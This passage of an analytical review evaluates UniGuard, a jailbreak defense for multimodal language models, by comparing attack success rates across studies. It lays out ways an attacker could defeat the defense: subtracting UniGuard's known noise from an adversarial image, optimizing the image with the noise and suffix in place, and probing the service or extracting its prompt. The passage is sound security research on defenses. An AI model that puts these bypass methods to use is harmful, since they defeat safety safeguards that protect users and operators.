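| FigStep (writes the request inside the picture) | 9.67 | 6.33 | 1.27 | 4.60 |
| MML (disguises the request so that the model must decode it) | 56.60 | 49.53 | 37.93 | 0.27 |

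An attack counts as successful only if the answer is harmful, does what the attacker asked and gives a fair amount of detail. This standard is closer to what people fear from a jailbreak than toxic wording, which UniGuard's own tests measured. The percentages are consistent with 1,500 attempts per attack, so chance is unlikely to explain even the small drop on FigStep.

UniGuard stops about 85% of the CS-DJ attacks and 70% of the HIMRD attacks that would otherwise succeed, but only about a third of the FigStep attacks and an eighth of the MML attacks. The weak results on FigStep and MML make sense because large lettering stays readable under strong noise that can spoil an adversarial image.

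AdaShield-S leaves the image unchanged and adds a longer handwritten prompt, which instructs the model to examine the image and the instructions step by step and tells it how to respond to a malicious request. It beats UniGuard on three of the four attacks, so a more carefully written prompt seems to protect better against hidden requests than UniGuard's additions do.

CS-DJ is the exception. Two other defenses, JailGuard and CIDER, also reduce its success rate to about 3%, though they barely help against FigStep and MML. Both defenses compare the original input with altered versions of it. Perhaps CS-DJ's collages stop working when the picture changes, in which case UniGuard's noise would also disrupt them.

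That explanation assumes that the test included the image noise, but Jia and colleagues don't specify whether they ran UniGuard (O) or UniGuard (P), or at which noise bound. They describe UniGuard as "adversarial purification" and AdaShield-S as "prompt augmentation", which suggests that they included the noise. Their comparison of add-on defenses also reports results only on attacks, so a defense that made GPT-4o refuse every cluttered picture would score very well on CS-DJ.

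The MML attack shows another problem with optimizing a defense on an older model. It succeeds less than 1% of the time against LLaVA 1.5, the model used to optimize UniGuard, even with no defense, probably because LLaVA can't decode the disguised request. GPT-4o can decode it, and the attack succeeds more than half the time.

Better safety training can matter more here than an added defense. MML succeeded in 15.27% of attempts against GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, with no defense added, compared with 49.53% against GPT-4o with UniGuard. However, CS-DJ succeeded more often against GPT-5 (9.73%) than against GPT-4o with UniGuard (3.53%).

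### The plain sentence by itself

Yeon and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks on LLaVA 1.5, but with only UniGuard's plain English sentence and no image noise. Their harmful requests came from MM-SafetyBench and two other safety datasets, which gave similar results. These are some of the attack success rates (%) on MM-SafetyBench:

| Attack | No defense | UniGuard's sentence | FlowGuard |
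|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 38.2 | 14.8 | 3.2 |
| PAIR (repeatedly rewrites the text of a request) | 53.4 | 41.0 | 11.8 |
| FigStep | 84.0 | 68.1 | 7.2 |
| VAJM (optimizes the image) | 51.0 | 44.3 | 6.1 |
| UMK (optimizes image and text together) | 96.0 | 82.4 | 8.7 |

The eight-word sentence stops about three fifths of the direct requests that would otherwise succeed, but less than a quarter of the jailbreaks in each of the other rows. This is to be expected, since the sentence is a request to behave well and jailbreaks are designed to make the model ignore such requests.

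VAJM is Qi and colleagues' attack, which the UniGuard paper also used. Here it could change each pixel by up to 16/255, and the sentence stopped about 13% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. In UniGuard's own ablation, the sentence alone stopped about a sixth of the unconstrained attacks. It is reassuring that the results roughly agree even though the two teams scored the answers differently. The agreement also supports the view that the sentence does little against adversarial images until something else has weakened them.

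The absolute rates are much less comparable. Yeon and colleagues report that FigStep succeeds in 84.0% of attempts against undefended LLaVA 1.5, while Jia and colleagues report only 15.47%. They used different requests and different rules for success. Jia and colleagues require a detailed answer, which lowers the success rate on a weak model that writes vague ones.

### Can an attacker undo the noise?

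Oh and colleagues optimized UniGuard's noise on an unconstrained adversarial image, which they call "the worst-case scenario", because they reason that a defense against such images should also handle constrained ones. But an unconstrained image is the worst case only in how much of the picture the attacker can change. The attackers in their tests optimized images without the noise or suffix in place.

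Many defenses against adversarial images have looked strong against existing attacks and then failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. UniGuard's noise looks especially vulnerable because it is the same for every image, so an attacker who knows the noise can subtract it.

Suppose an attacker has an image x that jailbreaks the undefended model, and knows the noise v. The attacker uploads x − v. UniGuard adds v, and the model receives

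(x − v) + v = x

For example, suppose the adversarial image needs a red value of 120 in a pixel where UniGuard's noise is −40. The attacker uploads 160, UniGuard subtracts 40, and the model gets 120.

This fails only near the limits of the brightness scale. If the image needs a red value of 230 in that pixel, the attacker would have to upload 270, but the maximum is 255, which reaches the model as 215.

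UniGuard's noise still leaves an attacker many possible images to choose from. At its usual bound of 64/255, the noise can make at most 64 of the 256 brightness levels unreachable for any color value, leaving at least 192. By Qi and colleagues' counting method, the number of possible images for MiniGPT-4 would fall from about 10 to the power 362,507 to no less than about 10 to the power 343,700.

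The attacker can also use that room directly, by repeating the original attack with the defense in place. The task is then to choose x so as to minimize

Σ −log p(y | q, s, x + v)

Here y is a harmful sentence the attacker wants, q is the system prompt and s is the text suffix. This is the original attack with the noise v and the suffix s added and held fixed. The noise doesn't block the gradient, because raising a color value in x by one level also raises it by one level in x + v, except at the limits of the color range. The optimizer can therefore compensate for pixels where simply subtracting the noise doesn't fully cancel it.

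The suffix is harder to remove, since the attacker can't delete text that UniGuard adds later. But the formula includes the suffix, so the optimizer searches for an image that works despite it. It might not always find one.

In UniGuard's ablation, 56% to 67% of unconstrained attacks succeeded against the suffix alone, compared with about 25% against the suffix and noise together. An attacker who canceled the noise but did nothing about the suffix might therefore succeed at roughly the higher rates. Optimizing against the suffix as well could bring the success rate closer to that of an undefended model.

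Subtracting the noise would leave its negative in the uploaded picture, which a person might notice. This matters only if the attacker wants someone else to upload the picture thinking it's an ordinary photograph, not if the attacker is the user.

### How much does secrecy help?

Oh and colleagues address this threat by assuming that attackers can't see the final prompt, which "remains accessible only to developers and administrators". If that is true, nobody outside can subtract the noise exactly. However, most of what was used to make the noise is public. Anyone can download LLaVA 1.5 and the 574 AdvBench strings, and the paper gives the algorithm, step size, batch size and noise bound. It also prints the plain sentence that UniGuard (P) uses as its text suffix, so attackers can know that half of the defense unless an operator rewords it.

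An attacker could use these materials to make a similar noise pattern, but probably not the same one. The pattern also depends on the adversarial image used for training and the order in which the optimizer samples the strings, and many different patterns could make those strings less likely.

Subtracting a wrong guess might even backfire. If the real noise in a pixel is +64 and the attacker's copy is −64, subtracting the copy adds another 64, so the model receives a value that is off by 128 levels.

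A more promising attack would be to make several noise patterns and optimize one image to work with all of them. The image might then work with UniGuard's real pattern too, much as an image that Schaeffer and colleagues optimized on eight similar models worked on a ninth. This sounds easier than their attack because only the noise would differ, not the model, but nobody seems to have tried it on UniGuard.

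Attackers can also learn from the defended service by sending many images and keeping the ones that work, without knowing what the noise looks like. Request limits and bans on suspicious accounts would slow them down, but those protections are separate from UniGuard. The suffix may leak more easily than the noise, since users can sometimes persuade a model to repeat its prompt.

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its key. UniGuard's noise could serve as the key, since each operator can make a private one. But an approximate copy of the noise may be enough for an attacker whose image tolerates small differences, whereas a cryptographic key must be exact. Secrecy also helps less if many operators share the same noise, because one leak would expose them all.

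UniGuard helps more on a closed model. Without the weights, an attacker can't compute the gradients for the formula above, even with exact copies of the noise and suffix. But most of that protection comes from keeping the weights secret, and the operator would have it without UniGuard.

This argument has not been tested. An actual attack might be harder than the formula suggests, for instance if the suffix works much better than expected against optimized images.

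### What an adaptive test looks like

Yeon and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own defense, FlowGuard. It compares the model's predictions, summarizes the comparison in four numbers, and blocks a request if those numbers look too unusual.

The adaptive attacker has access to the model's gradients and knows how FlowGuard works. It therefore pursues two goals at once, a harmful answer and four numbers close to the average for harmless requests. A weight, λ, sets how much the second goal counts:

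| λ | Attack success before blocking (%) | Anomaly score (normally blocked above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 88.2 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 42.1 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 0.48 |

The attack nearly always produces harmful text when λ is zero, but it is easy to detect; when λ is 10, it evades FlowGuard but rarely works. Yeon and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot both succeed and avoid detection.

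The evidence is good but not conclusive. The four settings tested leave a large gap between 1 and 10, where some attacks might both work and escape detection. The scores are averages, so individual attacks may still get through. The attacker also aimed for the average of harmless requests instead of attacking the detector's score directly, so a better attack may exist.

A second test checked whether FlowGuard would miss an attack in which the text and the picture both push the model toward the same first word. It used 200 harmful requests, with the text and the picture optimized separately to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. These attacks succeeded 86.4% of the time without a defense and 11.2% of the time with FlowGuard.

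An attacker who knows UniGuard wouldn't face the trade-off in the table, because UniGuard has no detector to evade. The attacker's image only has to make the model produce harmful text with the noise and suffix in place. Testing such an attack would therefore be simpler than testing one against FlowGuard, and would take about as much computation as the original attack. Neither version of the UniGuard paper includes this test, and the omission is more serious because the test would be easier to run.

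### Where UniGuard could still help

Oh and colleagues don't present UniGuard as complete protection. They write that "few defense strategies can guarantee complete coverage" and warn against relying on a single system. The warning is fair, but it is about new kinds of attack and doesn't mention that an old attack might work again once an attacker knows the noise UniGuard adds.

An operator could regularly generate new noise, so that a leaked pattern soon becomes useless. This would stop attackers from subtracting the exact noise, but perhaps not from using an image that works with many patterns. A service could also keep a pool of patterns and choose one at random for each request. An image that worked with only one pattern in ten would then usually fail, but an attacker who could keep trying would need about ten attempts on average. The operator would also have to check whether each new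 pattern makes the model less helpful, because the optimization doesn't account for helpfulness.

Using UniGuard as one layer among several makes more sense. MLLM-Protector, which checks the model's answers, stops nearly all MML attacks, the ones UniGuard handles worst in Jia and colleagues' comparison. UniGuard does better on CS-DJ. With both defenses, the success rate on CS-DJ should be no higher than UniGuard's 3.53%, because the filter would only remove harmful answers. On MML it should be close to the filter's 0.27%, unless UniGuard changed the answers so that the filter had more trouble recognizing harmful ones.

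Yeon and colleagues likewise recommend FlowGuard as part of a "broader safety stack". But each layer can add its own refusals of harmless requests. If an attacker cancels UniGuard's noise, the stack's protection comes only from its other layers and whatever the suffix still provides.

UniGuard makes the most sense against people who reuse adversarial images they find online. They may lack the skill or patience to optimize a new one, and their images come from attacks on an undefended model. UniGuard's own tests on LLaVA 1.5 covered a similar case, so those results are relevant here. But such images transfer poorly between models, so the protection matters only on the few models where they work.

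Anyone who only wants harmful text from an open model like LLaVA can download the model and run it without UniGuard. The defense therefore matters mainly when an attacker wants something from a particular service, such as getting a company's chatbot to insult its customers. Such an attacker is also more likely to study the service's defenses.
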